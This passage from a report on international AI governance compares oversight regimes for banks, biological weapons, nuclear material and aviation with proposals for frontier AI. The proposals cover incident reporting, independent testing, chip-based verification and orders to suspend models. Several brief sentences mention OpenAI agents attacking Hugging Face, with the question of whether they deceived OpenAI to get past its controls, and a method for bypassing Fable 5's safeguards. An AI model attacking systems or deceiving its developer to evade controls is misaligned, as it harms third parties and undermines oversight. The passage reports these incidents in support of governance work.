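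Waiting for something worse is a gamble. Finkel, an engineer and Australia's former chief scientist, points out that governments would have to hope for an event bad enough to shock them but not catastrophic. Suppose each year carries a 10 per cent chance of a severe warning and a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Even if every warning led to an effective agreement, the chance of the catastrophe coming first would be about 9 per cent. If only half did, it would be about 17 per cent.

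Preparation improves those odds, and both sides of the debate can support it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft treaties and agree on unacceptable risks in advance, give AI security institutes formal powers in a crisis, and set up direct lines of communication between rivals. Chatham House suggests leaving disputes about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments are ready to approve the text. That makes drafting easier, but talks are most likely to fail on these questions, and governments would have to settle them during an emergency. It would be better to agree on at least minimal verification beforehand, since inspectors need time to build equipment and gain trust.

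### What the objections would rule out

Only two of the objections, in their strongest form, deny that international governance is possible. One is that no one can control complex systems, and the other is that rivals cannot make each other keep an agreement. The argument from complexity fails as a general claim, because people can limit the spread of a disease or a bank failure that they did not predict. The argument about rivals is right under certain conditions. In the game, inspections alone will not stop a government that expects to gain more from racing than it could lose in a catastrophe.

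Someone who accepts the objections about premature rules and captured agencies can still support an agreement, as long as its thresholds expire and no single body has unchecked power. These demands conflict, because revising rules quickly requires delegating authority, while preventing abuse requires limiting it. Governments could reconcile them by letting experts change technical details quickly and reserving major decisions, such as whether to ban a type of system, for themselves.

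Some object to restraint because it would forgo benefits of AI or neglect its present harms. Better inspections would not answer these objections. A supporter of restraint has to show that a particular measure reduces the risk enough to justify its drawbacks, and that the people it disadvantages get something in return. Someone can also accept the drawbacks of a narrow rule but not those of a general pause, so this dispute has to be settled measure by measure.

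## What regimes for finance, weapons and aviation have achieved

Governments have supervised banks, weapons and aircraft across borders for decades, and the results can be used to test the arguments about international institutions. Political scientists use the word "regime" for the treaties, organisations and routines that deal with one issue. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the regimes for eight hazards, from nuclear war to asteroids, and for two underlying weaknesses, inequality and ecological collapse.

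Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covers several of the worst hazards, including nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually without strong means of making states comply. No central body foresees such risks or coordinates the response to them. The level of cooperation also bears little relation to the danger. Rhodes and Kemp expect a super-volcanic eruption about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand, yet countries cooperate far more closely on asteroids. One reason may be that a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid, while nobody can stop a volcano. The clearest success in the survey is the agreement that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

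In their 2019 survey, Rhodes and Kemp found no international law that directly governed the development of highly capable AI systems, and they expected no early progress on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Countries have since made a little progress on these weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they agreed in November 2026 to spend two years drafting an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. Pandemic rules have advanced further. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but nine rounds of talks have since failed to settle how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result. The new deadline is May 2027, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

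A survey of this kind records which rules exist and where they are weak, but showing how much worse things would have been without those rules requires a closer study of individual regimes.

### Banks before and after 2008

Before the financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Forum were the international bodies responsible for financial stability. They had able staff and good data. Yet in April 2007 the IMF judged that trouble in American subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) was "not likely to pose a serious systemic risk" (Goldin and Kutarna, *Risk and Complexity*, 2017).

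Goldin and Vogel attribute the mistake mainly to the rules' focus on individual banks. Under Basel II, the international capital rules of the time, large banks could use their own models to estimate their risks. They could also pass risks on through credit default swaps, contracts in which another firm pays if a borrower defaults, and that firm could pass the risk on again. These transfers made each bank look safer without reducing the total risk.

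Suppose ten banks each have $10 billion in capital and lend $100 billion in a different regional housing market. If one market collapses and half the money lent there is lost, one bank loses $50 billion and fails. Now suppose the banks first swap loans until each owns a tenth of every market. The same collapse costs each bank $5 billion, and all ten survive. But if three markets collapse, each bank loses $15 billion and all ten fail, whereas only three would have failed without the swaps. A supervisor who checked the banks one at a time in a normal year would have approved of the swaps.

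Incentives made this worse. Goldin and Vogel describe how banks lobbied their regulators, and how London and New York competed for business by keeping regulation light. Many supervisors did not understand the new products, and economists reassured them that the economy had become more stable. Better information alone might therefore have changed little. Goldin and Kutarna doubt that politicians would have acted even if more people had understood the danger, because voters enjoyed easy credit and the costs of restraint would have come before the benefits.

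After the crisis, the G20 group of large economies turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators. Goldin and Vogel complained in 2010 that it had a handful of staff, no inspectors and no sanctions. The FSB still cannot compel anyone, and its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) repeats that FSB decisions "shall not be binding". Enforcement is up to national supervisors, who can fine a bank, stop its dividends or close it.

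The capital rules changed more. Basel II required banks to hold common equity, the safest kind of capital, equal to only 2 per cent of their assets, weighted for risk. Basel III raised this to 7 per cent, including a buffer that a bank may use in bad times if it cuts dividends and bonuses. The roughly 30 banks whose failure would do the most harm worldwide need another 1 to 3.5 per cent. One of these banks with risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion therefore needs at least $80 billion of common equity, up from $20 billion under Basel II.

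Regulators set the extra capital requirement by scoring each bank's size, complexity, foreign business and links with other institutions, and how hard it would be to replace. Goldin and Vogel had feared that the reforms would ignore the links between banks, but regulators included them. However, a bank with $1 trillion in assets can hold $5 billion less capital if it drops one step on the scale, so it has a reason to shrink its business just before the reporting date and expand again afterwards. The Basel Committee (2026), which writes these rules, did not publish its final amendments against such "window dressing" until October 2026, about 15 years after introducing the scores.

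There is fair evidence that the reforms worked. The largest banks doubled their capital ratios after 2011, according to Investment Executive's *Big banks bolstered by reforms*. The FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced systemic risk and brought society more benefits than costs. But the FSB was evaluating reforms it had helped to design. Few large banks had failed since the reforms, so it had to rely on indirect signs such as what investors seemed to expect. Banks came through the COVID-19 pandemic well, helped by enormous government support for the economy.

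Credit Suisse provided a harder test of the reforms in March 2023. It was on the list of globally important banks and met its capital requirements, but depositors lost confidence and withdrew their money. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down but instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees and emergency central bank loans. No worldwide chain of failures followed, which counts in favour of the reforms. Still, the authorities did not trust the plan enough to use it, and the takeover made UBS even larger.

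Countries have not implemented the programme fully, consistently and on time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025), and the FSB (2026) has been looking for the causes of a slowdown. The FSB's priorities for 2027 include AI, as well as hedge funds and other lenders outside the banking rules, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

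The FSB has at least corrected its advice on AI quickly. In July 2026 it advised banks to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". By October it had withdrawn that advice and warned that AI agents do not reason like people, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. The Basel Committee's capital standards change more slowly and bind banks only once national authorities adopt them.

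### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and almost every country has joined. It defines the forbidden activity by its purpose instead of listing organisms, so it will cover a pathogen designed as a weapon with AI in 2030 without any amendment. Many technical thresholds, by contrast, become outdated as technology changes. But checking compliance with the convention requires establishing intent, because the same fermentation tank can produce a vaccine or anthrax.

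The Biological Weapons Convention has no body to check compliance. Rhodes and Kemp counted three people in its support unit, compared with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has an annual budget of around €70 million. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action.

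One of those members, the Soviet Union, was the worst known violator. It helped to sponsor the convention and expanded its secret weapons programme at about the same time, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and outsiders learned the programme's extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility for the outbreak in 1992. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

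Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and admit visitors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive research.

The first of these objections has some merit. If a country has 10,000 suitable laboratories and inspectors visit 100 at random each year, a single secret laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of a visit in any year and less than a 10 per cent chance over ten years, and a visit might reveal nothing. But if intelligence or a defector narrows the search to 200 sites, the same 100 visits have a 50 per cent chance of including the right one. Sverdlovsk was a case of this second kind, because the town was already known. An inspection body would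 probably have been poor at discovering a programme nobody suspected, but quite useful for settling a suspicion.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched countries destroy all their declared chemical weapons, a task that ended in 2023. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but UN and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Inspectors could establish the facts but could not punish a country with a powerful protector. Chemical weapons also make inspections look somewhat more effective than they would be for biological weapons, because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a biological weapon can start from a vial.

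Diplomats have tried again to strengthen the biological ban. A review conference in December 2022 set up a working group whose tasks include compliance and verification, according to a US statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. At the group's second-to-last session, in August 2026, delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology but remained divided over transfer controls, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some countries want easier access to biological technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations to the next review conference, in 2027. Khotcholava (2026), at the UN's disarmament research institute, argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to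 address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must also cover threats that AI makes possible.

The ban on biological weapons has some value. Rhodes and Kemp judge the international norm against these weapons to be strong, and a government that wanted them today would have to hide them from its own scientists and citizens as well as from other countries. It is unclear how much of this restraint is due to the convention, since most armies have never found the weapons very useful.

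### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has inspectors and something they can measure. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors work rather like bank auditors:

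missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can check a store of sealed fuel rods by counting them. But a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore add cameras, seals and laboratory samples, which can reveal a diversion too small to show up in the accounts.

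In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant, and the mixture of isotopes in the dust indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then suspended its withdrawal during talks with the United States. A deal in 1994 froze its plutonium production for eight years. After the deal broke down, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given other governments more than a decade's warning, but none found a penalty or a reward that prevented the test.

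Throughout the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect Iraq's secret work on enriching uranium, even though part of it took place at the site they were visiting. They regularly checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order, but the agency had no practice of inspecting undeclared buildings. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, but countries can decline to sign it.

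In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine are known or believed to have them. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency helped, but so did the expense of building a bomb and the American security guarantees that persuaded several allies they did not need one. Rhodes and Kemp point out that existing arsenals are large enough to cause a nuclear winter, and the agency has no authority to reduce them.

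### Shared standards for aircraft

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to negotiate rules for international aviation. The United States, which made most of the aircraft, wanted "freedom in the air", while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to Regroup Playbook, the conference left this commercial dispute to later deals between pairs of countries and agreed instead on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

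The resulting Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose standards now fill 19 annexes. National regulators apply them to airlines and manufacturers. Since 1999 ICAO has audited the regulators, and countries can act on what they learn about one another. The US bars new services by airlines from countries whose oversight it finds deficient, and since 2006 the EU has published a list of airlines that may not fly there. Countries can impose these penalties without a world court because each can close its own airports to an unsafe airline.

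Flying has become remarkably safe. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a co-author calculated the risk that a passenger on a commercial flight dies in an accident or attack:

| Period | One death per |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 over about 47 years, halving roughly every nine years. ICAO's contribution to this is harder to determine. Before the audits began, the risk was already halving about every 11 years, and from the 1990s to 2022 it halved about every eight. That small acceleration fits the view that audits help, but engines, radar, simulators and collision alarms improved at the same time. The risk remains far higher in many poorer countries, although they belong to the same convention.

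Regroup Playbook attributes much of aviation's safety to how the industry treats mistakes. Investigators look for causes and leave blame to others, so pilots and airlines can report near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them. Gross negligence and deliberate misconduct remain punishable. Unlike AI incident reports, aviation reports from different countries can be compared because they use a common set of categories.

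The aviation regime has also failed. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings. American regulators had left much of the safety review to Boeing, and most other countries had accepted the American certificate, so one flaw entered fleets around the world. After the second crash, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft before the United States did, which is a practical argument for having several authorities with the power to act alone.

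### Where AI fits

The table compares the regimes on four points that seem to matter in their histories, and includes three kinds of AI-related technology as of late 2026.

| What the rules control | Can inspectors see it? | Who holds it? | Do holders gain by complying? | What happens to violators? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large banks | Partly, through accounts the banks supply | About 30 banks of global importance | Somewhat: more trust, but costlier capital | National supervisors can fine or close them |
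| Biological weapons | Hardly, since peaceful laboratories use the same equipment | Any country with modern laboratories | Little | Complaint to the Security Council, open to veto |
| Nuclear material | Well at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | A few dozen countries | Yes: civilian technology, fewer armed neighbours | Security Council sanctions, with mixed results |
| Airliners | Yes | Airlines in nearly every country, few large manufacturers | Strongly: access to foreign airports | Other countries refuse their flights |
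| Frontier models | Data centres yes, copies and abilities poorly | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Somewhat: more trust, but a smaller lead | Fines in the EU, no international penalty |
| Openly released models | The release yes, later use hardly | Anyone with suitable computers | Users gain little | Penalties on the developer, no recall of copies |
| Biological tools | DNA orders yes, design software hardly | Thousands of laboratories, fewer DNA suppliers | Suppliers gain if large buyers insist on screening | Loss of federal research money in the US |

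Aviation has favourable answers in almost every column and the best results. The biological weapons ban has the least favourable answers and the largest known violation. This fits the reasoning about a race between two rivals, where an agreement holds by itself only if each side gains from keeping it.

Frontier models most resemble nuclear material, since few organisations can make either and both need large, visible plants. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority modelled on the IAEA. Regroup Playbook objects that anyone can copy software. This is a serious objection because the accounting equation would not reveal a copied model. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium shrinks the stock by 8 kilograms, but copying a model leaves the original with the developer, so the accounts still balance. Inspectors could count advanced chips much as they count plutonium, which would tell them something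 about who can train a large model but little about where finished models have gone.

Openly released models can be controlled only before release. Afterwards, enforcement faces a problem similar to that of the ban on biological weapons, which has to cover thousands of ordinary laboratories, except that a user of a model does not even need a laboratory. A regime for these models would have to focus on what developers may publish and accept that a mistaken release cannot be undone.

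Biological design software is almost as hard to monitor as openly released AI models, but American screening rules for DNA suppliers resemble aviation rules in making access to a market depend on compliance. They provide less leverage than aviation rules do, because a supplier can do without American research customers more easily than a long-haul airline can do without foreign airports.

Regroup Playbook would use the 1944 Chicago bargain as a model for AI, with common safety rules for everyone and separate deals on export controls and access to computing power. This is promising for incident reports and technical terms but less convincing for limits on dangerous models. Airline customers pay for safety because they are the ones who die when an aircraft crashes. But an AI developer's worst accidents may kill people who never used its product, and the tests that could prevent those accidents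 delay the product's release. Negotiating limits on dangerous models therefore also means negotiating over competition, which the Chicago negotiators were able to keep separate from safety.

### Limits of the comparison

Aviation became safer by learning from its disasters. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and a crash kills at most a few hundred people, so investigators have been able to study many failures and correct them one by one. Nobody can improve a safeguard against a global catastrophe that way. Finance had the most direct experience of the four regimes with failures that spread through a system, yet its experts were still confident and wrong a few months before the financial crisis.

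The choice of cases is another weakness. People who want an international body for AI tend to study the IAEA and ICAO because those bodies exist and have had some success. Regimes that never formed, such as those for cyberwarfare and solar geoengineering that Rhodes and Kemp found missing, left no institution to study. If eight out of ten well-known successes had inspectors, but so did 32 out of 40 forgotten failures, the successes would not be evidence that inspections help. And with four cases that differ in several ways, many explanations are possible. Aviation may have succeeded because its aircraft are visible, because compliance brings benefits, or because one country dominated the industry in 1944 and could set the terms.

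The record is also incomplete in a way that favours weak regimes. Inspectors find evidence of cheating, so a regime that employs them can look worse than one that does not. In 1988, a count of confirmed violations of the biological weapons ban would have omitted the Soviet programme, although it was then near its peak.

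## Rules for developers and the power to stop them

To stop a dangerous AI model before it does harm, governments would have to learn of the danger, which is the purpose of reporting rules, and independent testers would have to confirm it. If the developer is in another country, someone would have to check its claims across the border. Some authority would also need the power to stop the model, and other countries would have to accept its right to use that power. In December 2026, the EU, South Korea and a few American states had binding rules covering some of these requirements, but no treaty provided for cross-border checks or joint decisions on frontier models.

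### Reporting dangers and incidents

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models it classifies as having systemic risk must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes this duty as depending on how a serious incident is defined. Article 3(49) defines it as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

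Suppose a developer finds in an internal test that its new model can plan an attack on a power grid. Nothing has happened yet, so the developer has no serious incident to report. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it should describe the danger in its risk report to the AI Office, but that report is not due until the model goes on the market.

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July, so a report would have been due on 3 August, about three weeks after the attack. New York's RAISE Act,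 which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but this doesn't help companies detect incidents sooner.

Outside these places, risk assessments mostly stay with whoever wrote them. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions and found that, as of 30 July 2026, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly did not.

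On 9 November 2026, in the Paris Call for AI safety and security, an initiative of French president Emmanuel Macron, a group of governments and companies promised to set up early warnings of serious cyber incidents and of cases in which people lose control of an AI system. They also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, Global News reports. This would help outsiders compare estimates that developers now produce in incompatible ways.

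Accounts differ on who signed the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News adds Japan, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the talks without signing. BetaKit counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

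The Call is voluntary, and the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. The most important missing rule would require developers to report a dangerous ability as soon as they find it, before release and before anyone is hurt.

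### Testing by outsiders

A developer can report only the dangers it has looked for. Under the AI Act, developers may run the required tests themselves. Signatories of the Code of Practice also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The Code binds only its signatories. Schwab and colleagues note that the EU's 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity. A formal European standard would carry more legal weight, but none exists yet for general-purpose models.

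The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The survey's summary counts only the EU provision as a binding duty on developers. Ninety provisions rely on self-assessment, and thirty allow for an independent tester. Most provisions name a kind of test but not the result that would count as failure. Tests of uplift, such as Active Site's laboratory trial, appear only twice. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, three of them in one document from New South Wales.

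Some outsiders get access without a law requiring it. OpenAI gave METR's investigators access after the Hugging Face attack, and Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that frontier developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Officials did not disclose which models were tested.

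Such access depends on goodwill and staff. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, writes in *What Should Be Done* that officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. The rest of the staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the time the government was deciding how to handle the newest models.

Who chooses and pays the testers also matters, because an auditor hired by a developer has a reason to be lenient if it wants another contract. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less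 likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

An AI regulator could likewise collect fees from all developers, assign testers to them and repeat some of the tests. These safeguards would work less well than they did in Gujarat, because far fewer people can test a frontier model than can measure smoke from a chimney. If only three organisations were qualified, developers would soon know all of them.

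Insurance is another way to give someone a stake in accurate tests. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. If it had ten equal members, each would bear a tenth of any other's losses, and so would want the others to be careful. But all ten would also save money if the standards were lax. No such insurer could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

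AI auditors also need to be tested. Regroup Playbook points out that companies want to sell AI audits against a globally recognised benchmark, but none exists. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, but neither had become law by the end of July 2026. Accreditation could include a practical exam, in which the regulator hides 20 known flaws in a model and counts how many the auditor finds.

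### Checking a developer in another country

A national regulator needs another government's consent to send inspectors to a developer in that country. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the journal Just Security, that rules can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. How far this is true depends on what the rules restrict.

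The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, has studied how to track computing power, check that nobody is conducting a large training run, and certify test results. Tracking is the simplest of the three. 4o4 AI's *Summary mechanisms to verify international agreements about AI development* describes inspectors who visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, much as American and Soviet inspectors checked missiles.

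Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one is a separate object, but the count would still have to be very accurate. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could not find 1 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in 29 days at 400 trillion operations a second each. Hiding them at one site would be hard because, with cooling, they might draw 140 megawatts, and a site that large would probably be visible to satellites. A cheat could spread them over many small sites, but the computation would be slower.

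Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing, because a chip used to answer customers' questions can usually train a model too. One method is to make each data centre record its work. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen pieces on a separate machine and check whether the results match the record. If 5 per cent of the work is secret training disguised by false records, inspectors who repeat 60 pieces have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one disguised piece (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

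No company or army would let a rival's inspectors read its records, so the separate machine would have to be sealed and report only whether the results matched. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools of this kind could make agreements credible without exposing anyone's secrets. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* also describes some approaches as workable, including computations that keep the data private, but it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons.

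Both sides would have to trust the sealed machine, and nobody has shown that two hostile governments would. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile. But the two countries never agreed on a chip design, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. A developer might also hand over a weaker model for testing, and even a test of the right model may miss what it can do.

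There is good evidence that methods from arms control work for counting chips in declared buildings. The evidence that secret training can be detected without seeing confidential data is much weaker, and there is no known way to confirm that a developer has not kept an extra copy of a model or sent one elsewhere.

A group of more than two dozen researchers proposes reducing the need for inspections by changing which chips are made. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Inspectors could then concentrate on a small number of factories, though they would still have to deal with the millions of chips that companies already own. The plan also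 assumes that the US and China both want a pause.

The choice of partners affects verification too. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, notes that arms agreements among many countries have had weaker verification than agreements between two, even for equally dangerous weapons. That strengthens the case for starting with the US and China. Any such deal would risk leaks of sensitive information, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists among the drawbacks of its own plan.

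Research on verification technology would be useful even before anyone agrees to use it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the US to develop the technology now because a government that waited until it needed to slow AI would have no means of doing so.

### Stopping a model

Once officials have confirmed a danger, they need the authority to act on it. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, less than the $5 billion that the company in the earlier example could earn by releasing a model early. Losing the European market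 would be a much stronger threat. But the Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and it cannot switch off a model for users elsewhere. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law does not authorize the state to order a model off the market.

Companies can act faster because they need no legal procedure and know what they are running. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The company paused training again in September after further incidents with its agents, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. But the company decides when it is confident enough. Its rivals can keep working in the meantime, so a long pause puts the company at a disadvantage.

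In June 2026, the US government intervened to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the US and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

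By the day after the directive, Anthropic was telling developers that requests to Fable 5 would fail, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Other Anthropic models kept running, so many customers could switch to an older one. But the order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off Americans and people who used the model for harmless work. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the interruption had affected customers in both countries and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run important technology without another's permission.

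The reasons for the directive were also unclear, because the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the method uncovered a few minor security flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension prevented any harm.

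On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the ban after Anthropic adjusted its protections, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. The suspension had lasted 18 days. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reports that users worldwide could use the model again on 1 July. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. Ball describes the result as licensing in all but name, with the added problem that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

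The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model within a day if the developer is under its control. The order could be more precise if it named the dangerous ability, blocked only the functions that provide that ability where possible, and expired after a week unless an independent test confirmed the danger. The developer should also know which test result would end the restriction.

Congress could write such conditions into law, but President Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. To override a veto, they would need the votes of about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and perhaps "kill switches", might win that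 many.

### Who decides for everyone else

The American directive cut off people in countries that had no say in it. Governments have set up or proposed several arrangements for sharing decisions about frontier AI, but as of December 2026 none of them had the power to give a developer orders.

| Initiative | Participants | Content | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Experts on the panel, all UN members in the Dialogue | Shared evidence and regular discussion | Established, no power to make rules |
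| Joint statement, 22 September | 21 countries and the European Commission at release | Mandatory tests before release, perhaps a new international body | Request to companies and governments |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Exchange of views, notice of incidents | Agreed in September, no verification |
| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and six company leaders | Internal controls, outside auditors, board committees | Voluntary |
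| Paris Call, 9 November | Six governments, several companies | Shared risk assessments, early warnings | Voluntary |
| "Manchester Charter" | Britain, for the G20 in 2027 | Human control, reporting, independent tests | Proposal |

Twenty-one countries and the European Commission had signed the September statement on the day it appeared, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Regroup Playbook later reported more than 30 countries for what appears to be the same text, presumably including governments that joined afterwards. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Norway and Singapore. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at release, so most frontier developers were outside the signatories' reach.

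Their most ambitious idea is an international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of ability. Such a body would need cross-border checks that nobody has yet demonstrated. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados and urged countries to create a framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times. The UN includes every government that a dangerous model might affect, which gives its decisions more legitimacy than those of a small group of states but also means that more governments might object.

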